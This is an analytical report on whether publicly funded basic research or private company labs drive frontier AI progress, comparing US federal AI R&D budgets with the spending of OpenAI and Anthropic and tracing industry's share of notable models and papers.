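# Basic Science and Private Labs as Drivers of Frontier AI Progress

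## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, solve mathematics problems and operate software, whereas earlier AI systems usually handled one task each. A few companies build most frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The companies draw on mathematics, computer science and physics that researchers developed over many decades, often in universities and with government money.

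People who study AI disagree about what follows from that history. Some hold that publicly funded science still contributes to AI progress, so a larger science budget would bring more capable systems sooner. Others think that a few companies now drive progress with their own money, staff and computers, and that public budgets have little effect on the pace. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because a few terms are used loosely, especially "basic research".

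### Basic research, applied research and development

Statistical agencies in many countries count research using the definitions in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets common statistical standards. The manual divides research and development (R&D) into three types by aim. Basic research is "experimental or theoretical work undertaken primarily to acquire new knowledge", with no particular application or use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes, and also adds some new knowledge.

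The manual gives an example of each type of research from computing. Studying the properties of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data is basic research. Studying how spammers operate in order to reduce spam is applied research. A start-up that turns researchers' code into marketing software is doing experimental development.

Real projects are often harder to classify. The OECD suggests asking how soon the results might be used and how wide the range of possible uses is, and it concedes that one team may do all three kinds of work at once. It also recognises "oriented" basic research, which has no specific use in view but serves a broad field where the funder expects uses to appear. Much of AI research fits that description. A study of why neural networks perform well on data they have never processed has no product in view, yet any company or ministry that pays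 for it expects something useful to come of it eventually. The OECD also warns against reading its three types as a sequence, because product development can raise questions for basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product.

The definition covers only the aim of the work, not who pays for it or where the researchers are employed. People tend to assume that basic research is publicly funded and that publicly funded research happens at universities. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the standard counterexample. In the mid-1960s two of its radio astronomers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, discovered the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. They later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery, though no telephone product depended on it.

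| Example | Aim | Who pays | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of the properties of algorithms, on a government grant | Basic | Public | University |
| Penzias and Wilson's radio astronomy | Basic | Private | Company |
| Spam-reduction project that an email provider sponsors | Applied | Private | University |
| Prototype aircraft under a defense contract | Development | Public | Company |

Such crossings are common. American companies do about as much basic research as American universities do applied research and development, judging by spending figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* puts that year's spending at $138 billion for basic research, $174 billion for applied research and $625 billion for experimental development. The agency estimates that basic research came to about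 $145 billion in 2024. Universities performed 48 percent of it and businesses 32 percent, or roughly $46 billion. Universities spent $118 billion on R&D in the 2024 fiscal year, and 37 percent of that, or about $44 billion, went to applied research and development.

On average, businesses still put a much smaller share of their R&D into basic research than universities do, at 6 percent in 2023 compared with 63 percent in fiscal 2024. But some of the work in private laboratories may be basic research, so evidence that these laboratories produce most AI advances would not settle whether basic research matters to AI.

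### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds examples through the network, measures the error in its output and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. Most leading models are transformers, a network design that uses a mechanism called attention to calculate which parts of the input are most relevant to one another.

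Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest training run, the network processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained at this stage to predict the next piece of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to follow instructions reliably.

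Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour, although artificially generated data now replace some of it. Finally, engineers combine the model with search tools, safety filters and an interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models.

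For most of the past decade, capabilities rose mainly because developers made training runs larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. This shift makes the sources of progress harder to trace, because developers disclose little about how they build their most advanced models.

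### Effective compute

AI researchers call computing power "compute" and measure training compute as the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI development from the research group Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark. One H100 cost about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² in a year of constant work.

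Raw operations are an incomplete measure, because better methods get more out of each one. Epoch AI, in its newsletter, defines software progress as the fall in the training compute that a given capability requires, through better algorithms or better data; estimates of its speed vary enormously. Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement:

E = C × A

C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to some starting point. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and sets A to 1 for that year's methods. For its next model, it doubles C to 2 × 10²⁵ and adopts methods that need only a fifth of the compute for the same result, so A is 5. Effective compute is then 2 × 10²⁵ × 5, or 10²⁶. The new model performs as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations and the old methods. On H100s at full speed, the new run takes about 670 chip-years, while the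 old methods would have needed about 3,300 for the same performance.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), from OpenAI, used this idea to compare the compute needed to train models in 2018 with what it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to the same capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the idea more exactly. If an old method reaches some level of performance with C operations, and a new method reaches it with C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. In the example above, f(10²⁶) is 5.

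The gain is written as f(C) because it can depend on the size of the run. A method might save a factor of five at 10²⁶ operations but hardly anything in a small experiment. A university group that invented such a method may struggle to recognise its value, since only a company with a very large computer would see the full saving.

The value of A also depends on how performance is measured. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, anyone who calculates effective compute must first choose a measure of performance, and a method that helps a great deal with one task may do little for another. Better data also raise A, including data that a company has bought from contractors. So does distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student is cheap, but someone must train the teacher first, and distillation does not by itself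 advance the frontier. A can therefore rise without a new scientific discovery.

To see where progress comes from, we can also split C. For a run of given length, the compute a company can use depends on how much it spends on chips (M) and how much computing each dollar buys (H), so effective compute is proportional to M × H × A. Epoch AI, whose model uses the same split, notes that better software (A) raises the value of every chip already in use, while better hardware (H) helps only with new purchases.

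### Three separate claims

The historical claim is that today's AI rests on past science. The present claim is that company laboratories now produce most of the advances. The marginal claim is that more money for science today would speed AI up, and less would slow it down. Economists use "marginal" for the effect of supplying a little more or a little less of something, as distinct from its total contribution so far.

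The historical claim can be true even when the marginal claim is false. There would be no practical way to train a large network without the chain rule of calculus, which mathematicians have known since the seventeenth century. Every training run uses it to calculate how a small change in each weight alters the final error. But a new grant program for research on the chain rule would not bring the next frontier model any sooner, because developers already know all they need to about it.

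Calculus is an easy case because the work is finished. In an active field, extra funding might have little effect on AI for other reasons. The results might not be used for thirty years, companies might have made the same discovery a few months later anyway, or a shortage of chips might be holding them back. But the present claim does not refute the marginal one. Even if companies made every recent advance, a cut in public research grants could still slow them some years later if their staff had trained on those grants.

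A simplified equation from *GATE* makes the difference between past and marginal contributions more precise. With A for the efficiency of methods and I for current spending on software research, Epoch AI assumes that

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here θ sets how productive research is overall. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is negative if old results make new ones easier to find and positive if researchers have already found the easy ones. The exponent λ sets how strongly growth responds to current spending. Past science is included in the current level of A and may account for nearly all of it. A change in this year's budget affects growth through I.

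Take λ as 0.5 and suppose, for illustration, that public money makes up 5 percent of I. If the government doubles its contribution, I rises by 5 percent and the growth rate of A rises by only about 2.5 percent. If efficiency had been growing by 100 percent a year, it would now grow by roughly 102.5 percent. This calculation is weak because it treats every research dollar alike. Public research might yield knowledge that companies build on but would not have funded themselves, and then a small budget could matter far more than its share of spending implies.

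Economists discuss that possibility in terms of spillovers, which are benefits of research that go to people or firms that did not pay for it. A company that uses a method from a university's paper receives a spillover. So does a university or rival firm that uses a method a company has published. Because a company that pays for research cannot collect all of the benefits, it has reason to do less research than would be best for society.

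The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses this argument to move from the historical claim to the marginal one. In CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, Chris Borges and Yutong Deng recall decades of federal support for machine learning, neural networks and language processing, observe that firms underinvest in research with wide benefits, and conclude that the federal government should spend more. The spillover argument supports the view that society would gain from more public research, but it does not show that frontier models would improve sooner. CSIS lists privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as the neglected subjects, and progress in these might make AI safer or easier to trust without making it much more capable.

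Warnings about budget cuts need similar care. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn*, reported fears for AI work at American universities. Damage to that work would be a loss, but how much it would slow the companies' models is a separate question. The economist Scott Wallsten argues in *Want AI Leadership?* that defunding science not aimed at AI helps hand the future of AI to America's competitors. His claim is about which country leads. If scientists who lose their American grants continue the same work elsewhere, the United States could fall behind while AI worldwide advances at much the same speed.

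### Who asks, and how science could reach AI

AI forecasters need an answer because their projections depend on how fast H and A will grow. *GATE* uses total research investment as its input, so a forecaster who expects public and private money to have different effects must add that distinction. Governments face the question whenever they set a science budget, particularly if the case for it rests on leadership in AI. The question is most awkward for philanthropic funders who value scientific progress but also worry that AI is advancing too quickly to be safe. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has long funded work on the risks of advanced AI and has also backed groups that campaign for faster scientific and technological development.

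Science could affect the pace of AI by three routes. The most direct is published methods. A researcher describes a better network design or training procedure, a company adopts it, and A rises. The second is chips, since physics, materials science and computer engineering determine H, which is how much computing a dollar buys. The third is people, because universities train many of the researchers companies hire, and those researchers can improve both methods and hardware. The delays differ widely. A company can try a published method within weeks, but a doctoral student takes several years to train, and a discovery in physics may take decades to reach a chip factory.

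## Public and private spending on AI research

Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 68 times the roughly $4.2 billion that the US government budgeted for AI research and development in the fiscal year that ended that September. The investment figure does not measure research spending, however, and the government figure depends on what officials choose to label as AI.

### What investors and companies spend

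The investment figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. China came second with $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom third with $5.9 billion. The world total was $344.7 billion, more than double the previous year's, and most of it came from a small number of deals, 28 of which exceeded $1 billion.

Funding rounds grew again in 2026. According to capefearadvisors in *OpenAI, adding it up*, OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March, led by Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its largest round in 2025 had raised $40 billion. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed to go public in October. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in cash.

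Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). That was roughly half of its total operating costs, which were about $17 billion based on revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing notes and other financial liabilities, so the net loss is a poor measure of research effort. Revenue reached $16.95 billion in the third quarter alone (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026), but higher costs pushed the company back into an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

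The best evidence of OpenAI's spending is a set of audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Where's Your Ed At). The Financial Times independently verified the documents. R&D accounted for $19.18 billion of the $34 billion in costs for 2025, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget.

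Epoch AI has also broken down the costs of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the table below, inference means running a finished model for users.

| Company and period | Total costs | R&D compute | Inference | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% (with other) | – |
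| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from official listing documents. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because Epoch AI estimated them from press reports before the company had filed anything, and it calls them somewhat speculative. R&D compute is the largest single item at all three companies.

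### What governments spend

US federal agencies report their computing research to a coordinating program called NITRD, which publishes the totals each year. NITRD separates "core" AI, which covers projects whose main purpose is AI research, from "cross-cutting" AI, which covers the AI share of projects with another main purpose, such as robotics or data management. The figures below come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), and the totals include both parts.

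| Federal AI R&D, $ billion | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2.24 | 2.36 | 1.83 |
| Cross-cutting AI | 1.67 | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| Total | 3.91 | 4.19 | 2.82 |
| National Science Foundation's part of the total | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computer science in American universities. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by $4.9 billion, or 55.8 percent, while holding AI and quantum research level, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). According to NITRD's later figures, however, the proposal would have cut the NSF's spending on core AI research from $549 million to $412 million and its total AI research spending by 42 percent. AI would still have fared better than the rest of the agency's computing research, which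 explains how the administration could describe it as a priority.

The request would cut total US federal R&D funding much less severely, by 6 percent from the year before to $181.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

Congress rejected most of the NSF cut. The spending law it passed in January 2026 gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than in 2025. NITRD's 2026 column lists the president's request rather than the enacted amounts, so actual federal spending on AI R&D that year was probably well above $2.8 billion. For fiscal 2027, the White House again sought cuts, proposing 10 percent less for nondefense R&D alongside $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). This would shift public money from research grants to supercomputers.

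European figures are smaller and less complete. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts, excluding research grants, across Europe between 2013 and 2024. This includes $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. British spending is rising quickly, with $454 million of the UK's total coming in 2024 alone. The European Commission says it aims to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes, which would make the EU's own AI spending comparable to the NSF's spending on AI research.

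In China the line between public and private money is harder to draw. State "guidance funds" buy stakes in companies and are meant to earn a return while serving government priorities. Stanford HAI cites estimates that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Its private investment figure for China, $12.4 billion in 2025, excludes this money and so understates what the country spends. The funds' AI investments averaged under $8 billion a year. Adding that average to the 2025 figure would bring the Chinese total to about $20 billion, still a fourteenth of the American figure. The funds may well have invested more than the average in 2025, since China announced a new $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies that March. SCSP (2024), an American think tank on technology competition, lists further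 support that these figures leave out, including subsidised computing power and government data for companies to train on.

### Why 68 to 1 is misleading

Investment is money that companies receive, while R&D is money they spend on research, sometimes years later. Anthropic's $131 billion in the bank counted as investment when it was raised, but the company has not yet spent it on research. The investment data also cover any AI company that has raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, including makers of drones, legal software and medical tools. Companies working on AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion in 2025, about 42 percent of the world total.

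Private investment figures can also understate spending on AI research, because they exclude the research that Google and Meta fund from their own profits. These companies' capital expenditure is not a good substitute. Google reported more than $150 billion of it in 2025, but data centers also run search engines, advertising and other companies' software. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding capital expenditure to investment would also count some money twice, because OpenAI can use investors' money to pay Microsoft, which can then spend it on chips.

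Companies that build frontier models spend most of their money on computing, and part of that computing serves customers. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, half of its total costs. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of this as R&D and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, which TechSpot takes to be mostly inference.

The public figure also has problems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, account for $1.26 billion of the $4.19 billion in fiscal 2025, more than any other agency. Much of that probably pays for using AI in medicine, which does little to improve AI itself. The NIH figure also seems to rest on a rule of thumb. NIH classifies 40.3 percent of its data-management research as AI in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 proposal. A count of actual projects would be unlikely to give the same share each time, especially since the proposal would cut that research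 by two-fifths.

The federal AI total also leaves out some related public work. The Department of Energy spent an estimated $772 million on supercomputers and their uses in fiscal 2025 but counted only $60 million of it as AI. NITRD's tables have no line for the intelligence agencies' research office, although it takes part in the program. A grant for the physics of new chip materials would not normally count as AI. Federal spending on computing research of every kind came to $11.6 billion, nearly three times the AI total.

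Estimates of US government spending on AI differ by source. Stanford HAI finds $20.4 billion in public AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year, while NITRD reports $3.9 billion for fiscal 2024 alone.

### A like-for-like comparison

OpenAI's 2025 accounts allow a better comparison because they separate R&D from other costs. The aim is to estimate how much the company spent on learning how to build better models and compare that with federal spending on AI R&D in fiscal 2025.

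OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs includes $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, $5.73 billion for sales and marketing and $1.57 billion for administration. OpenAI classes the remaining $19.18 billion as R&D. This breakdown assumes that the company has put its costs under the right headings. It may not be exact, because $527 million of the payments to Microsoft are counted as sales and marketing, which suggests that some computing costs are there as well.

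If the whole $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft for R&D bought computing, the remaining $8.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending covered salaries, shares given to staff, data and other computing suppliers. The $10.59 billion fits Epoch AI's earlier projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, though it is probably a little low as an estimate of all computing because it leaves out those other suppliers.

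Some of the computing went into final training runs, which produce the models a company releases and are closer to production than to research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated their share at three companies. They converted the published or estimated number of operations behind each released model into hours of chip time and multiplied those by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3 an hour. They then divided each company's total by its R&D compute spending. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data and unreleased models.

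These estimates are rough. The MiniMax figure falls to about 12 percent without the company's video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. But all three companies spent far more on exploration than on final runs, despite large differences in size and business. If final runs made up 9.6 to 22.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2025, they cost $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion, and experiments and other research cost $8.2 billion to $9.6 billion.

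Salaries are the hardest part to estimate, because OpenAI's accounts as published do not list them separately. MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar of R&D compute, and Z.ai spent 39 cents. At the lower rate, OpenAI's research staff would have cost $3.6 billion, which is a reasonable minimum because the company is known for very high pay. The maximum is the whole $8.59 billion.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Low, $ billion | High, $ billion |
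|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research computing | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Research staff (high figure includes data and other costs) | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Research total, without final training runs | 11.8 | 18.2 |

The result depends as much on how public spending is defined as on how the company's spending is defined. The widest definition of federal spending includes the medical work described above. The narrowest counts only core AI research at the NSF and at DARPA, the military agency that funds speculative technology. These two agencies are the most likely to support new methods.

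| Federal AI R&D, FY2025 | $ billion | OpenAI's research as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Core and cross-cutting, all agencies | 4.19 | 2.8 to 4.3 |
| Core only, all agencies | 2.36 | 5.0 to 7.7 |
| Core only, NSF and DARPA | 0.87 | 13 to 21 |

The middle row is probably the fairest comparison, since it covers projects whose main purpose is AI without requiring a guess about which agencies matter. By that measure, one company spent five to eight times as much on AI research as the whole federal government. Across all rows, the multiple ranges from about 3 to 21. Including the final training runs would raise these multiples only slightly.

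Under the same assumptions, Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 gives a research total of $4.6 billion to $6.6 billion, at least as much as federal AI R&D on the widest definition. The upper end is generous because it counts every employee as a researcher. Together the two companies spent roughly 7 to 11 times the federal core budget. Including Google, Meta and others would widen the gap, but they do not publish comparable accounts for AI.

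The gap between private and public spending is also growing fast. OpenAI's total R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, while federal spending on AI R&D rose by 7 percent. OpenAI's total was twice the federal AI figure in 2024 and 4.6 times that figure in 2025.

The comparison depends most on the assumption that a dollar of computing counts as research in the same way as a dollar of salary. Without any computing, OpenAI's research spending falls to between $3.6 billion and $8.6 billion, or about 0.9 to 2 times the broadest federal total. That range understates OpenAI's relative spending, because the federal figure still includes some computing. Even so, most of the difference between OpenAI and the federal government lies in what each can spend on computing. The gap will therefore look modest to someone who thinks new ideas come mainly from people with time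 to think, but very large to someone who thinks ideas are worth little until researchers test them at scale.

The comparison also cannot show spending on basic research alone. Both the federal figures and OpenAI's include applied work and development, and neither source breaks down its AI spending by type.

### The $32 billion target

The United States once considered spending far more public money on AI research. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it on keeping up with rivals in AI. In its 2021 final report, the commission recommended doubling nondefense AI R&D spending every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

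Spending never came close to the plan, which implied $16 billion for fiscal 2025. NITRD's total for that year, excluding the military agencies, is $3.3 billion, about a fifth as much. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $2.2 billion on the same basis, or 7 percent of the plan's target for that year. Even if Congress kept every agency at its 2025 level, the total would be only about a tenth of the target.

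If the government had met the target of $32 billion a year, public spending on AI research in 2026 would have exceeded OpenAI's total R&D spending in 2025. It would still have been less than the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, though that sum also covers inference. The commission recommended the target before ChatGPT existed, when that much funding would have given the government a dominant position in AI research.

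### Capacity and ideas

Spending figures are good evidence of who can afford to do what. Even by the low estimate, OpenAI's final training runs in 2025 cost more than the NSF's entire AI research budget. An American university that depends on federal grants cannot train a frontier model or test most new methods at that scale. These limits help explain why companies now release most notable models.

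Spending figures are much weaker evidence of where ideas come from, because they do not record spillovers. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can skip many costly experiments by learning from publications, rumours or the outputs of a leading model. They expected such companies to devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

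The same difficulty applies to ideas that start in universities. Suppose a professor develops a training method on a $300,000 grant and publishes it, and a company then spends $100 million adapting it to a frontier model. The accounts would correctly show more than 300 private dollars for every public one, and the professor could not have paid for the company's work. But the accounts would not show that the method came from the grant, or whether the company would have found it anyway.

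## Which institutions produce frontier models and AI papers

Companies build almost all of the most advanced AI models, but universities write most AI research papers. Stanford HAI publishes counts of both, and its latest figures are from 2025 for models and 2024 for papers.

| Sector | Notable models, 2025 | Share of AI publications, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 (91.6%) | 11.5% |
| Academia | 1 (1.1%) | 68.1% |
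| Industry and academia jointly | 5 (5.3%) | – |
| Government | – | 12.4% |
| Nonprofit organisations | – | 4.6% |
| Other | 2 (2.1%) | 3.3% |

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95 models. Counting only models makes it look as if universities have almost left the field, while counting only papers makes companies look like minor contributors. Both counts depend on which models and papers are included and how they are credited to institutions.

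### How a model becomes notable

The model counts come from a database that Epoch AI maintains. To enter it, a model must learn from data, have gone through actual training and have reliable documentation. It then counts as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- training compute that cost over $1 million in 2023 prices, or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
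- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The conditions on users and cost favour companies. A model rarely gains a million users unless someone turns it into a product, and an expensive training run makes a model notable even if it breaks no record. Few university researchers could train a model expensive enough to qualify. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train models. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu used, $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip, running four GPUs continuously would cost roughly $53,000 to $105,000 a year. The researcher would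 have to train one model for 10 to 19 years to reach $1 million.

Size matters even more in Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model, which is any model among the top ten by training compute when it is released. Under that definition, a university that found a more efficient method would still need more computing power to reach the frontier.

Universities have a better chance of qualifying through citations, but these take years to accumulate, and Epoch AI has raised the threshold from 1,000. In its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI listed 61 notable models for 2024, none of them purely academic, and warned that important academic work is often recognized late. The next edition listed 98 for the same year. The 2025 count will probably grow too, but hardly enough to change companies' large lead. If Epoch AI added 20 academic models for 2025 and no others, companies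 would still have built 76 percent of the total.

Epoch AI's database includes only trained models, so it excludes theory and would exclude much other basic research. Epoch AI gives the example of an early work on "neural-analog reinforcement systems", which it leaves out despite considering it historically significant.

A model's sector label can also fail to show that a university contributed. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* explains that Epoch AI calls a model an industry–academia collaboration only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from each sector. According to Stanford HAI, Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois to three. Since only one model that year was purely academic, at least three of Tsinghua's must appear under another label.

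### How a paper gets its sector

To count AI publications, Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. A program called the CSO Classifier compares each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computing topics and picks out the papers on AI. It found about 258,000 for 2024, or 41 percent of all computer science publications in the catalogue. The count covers only work in English.

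OpenAlex takes each author's institution from the paper or, if the paper does not give one, infers it from the author's recent publications. A researcher who has just moved from a university to a company may therefore still count as an academic. OpenAlex also often has no usable institution for an author. The authors' country is unknown for 39 percent of the 2024 publications, and Stanford HAI leaves papers with unknown affiliations out of its sector shares. If sectors are missing about as often as countries, academia's 68.1 percent share is calculated from only about three-fifths of the papers.

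The catalogue may also miss some of the most important research. AI researchers usually present their leading results at conferences, but *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that existing databases hold mainly journal articles and lack information on conferences. It therefore extracts authors and affiliations directly from conference papers.

Companies have a larger share of papers at the leading conferences. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 6,500 papers on foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) submitted to eight of these conferences between 2022 and 2024. The senior author worked at a university for 4,851 papers and at a company for 1,425. The company share was 22 percent, nearly twice that in OpenAlex, and Google and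 Microsoft each produced more papers than any single university. However, classifying papers by their senior author is crude, because a paper with a professor as senior author counts as academic even if company staff did most of the work.

Companies wrote about 24 percent of AI publications in the United States and 18 percent in China, the two countries that produced 80 of the 95 notable models. The world figure of 11.5 percent therefore understates companies' share of publications where most frontier development happens.

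Hao and colleagues also examined who funded the conference papers. Only about 15 percent of the papers named a type of funder. Of those, 85.5 percent reported government money and 29.3 percent reported corporate money, with some reporting both. The government share among all the papers is probably much lower, because academics usually have to acknowledge their grants, while a company's own researchers have no grant to acknowledge.

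### The most-cited papers

A publication count gives a paper on a routine application the same weight as one that changes how companies train models. Citations are one way to tell them apart. The table below uses Stanford HAI figures to show which sectors produced each year's 100 most-cited AI publications. It omits two papers from 2022 whose authors' sectors are unknown.

| Authors | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
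|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 34 | 27 | 42 |
| Companies only | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Companies with universities | 31 | 35 | 25 |
| Other | 18 | 17 | 26 |

The number from companies alone fell slightly again, to six in 2024. Companies contributed to more than six of that year's top papers, since Google had seven, at least one of which it must have written with partners from another sector. Joint papers do not explain the decline, because the total of joint and company-only papers also fell, from 54 in 2022 to 32 in 2023.

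Companies might have produced less influential research after 2022, or they might have published less of it. Stanford HAI favours the second explanation, noting that many industrial laboratories now publish less often or disclose fewer details. The model counts support this view, because industry's share of notable models should have fallen if companies had run short of good ideas, but it kept growing and reached 91.6 percent in 2025. The fall from 19 papers to six is therefore poor evidence that universities have become more important to AI progress.

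Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. The most-cited publications of 2023 included technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers often cite such reports because they used the model in an experiment, even if they learned no method from the report. Big Tech papers may also receive some of their citations from one another. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that these papers have higher citation impact but are also more insular. It describes earlier work in which collaborations between companies and universities had the greatest influence, which fits the many joint papers in the table.

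### When companies took the lead

Universities released more notable models than companies until 2014, and companies have led since. Stanford HAI takes that date from Epoch AI's records, which Our World in Data charts from 1950 to November 2026. The 2014 change falls in the better-documented part of those records. In June 2026, they included only 215 models from before 2010, mostly ones that appear in textbooks and reviews, and more than 3,300 from later years.

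Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, began to outperform older methods in 2012. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and elite universities, defined as the top 50 in a world ranking, increased their presence at major AI conferences after that year. Other universities fell behind the companies, which Ahmed and Wahed attributed to unequal access to computing power, but academia as a whole did not decline in the same way.

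The shift was sharper among large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied about 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter by training compute for their time. Academic laboratories built around 65 percent of these in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of only company researchers built 81 percent of them.

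Besiroglu and colleagues excluded models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, that qualified only because many people used them or because a company had deployed them in a notable way. Commercial popularity therefore cannot explain why companies overtook universities. Selecting models by training compute does favour companies, but it also favoured them in 2010, when universities were still ahead.

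Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported similar results in *Science* in 2023. They found that industry produced 96 percent of the largest models in any given year and 91 percent of the leading benchmark models, according to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

Thompson contrasted AI with the drug industry, where universities can afford to identify new drug targets and companies pay for clinical trials. He argued that AI work is harder to divide this way because developers must build new functions on top of an entire existing model. His argument explains well why universities cannot produce something like ChatGPT, but it is less convincing for individual methods. Researchers can try many of these on small models first, although some show their full value only at large scale.

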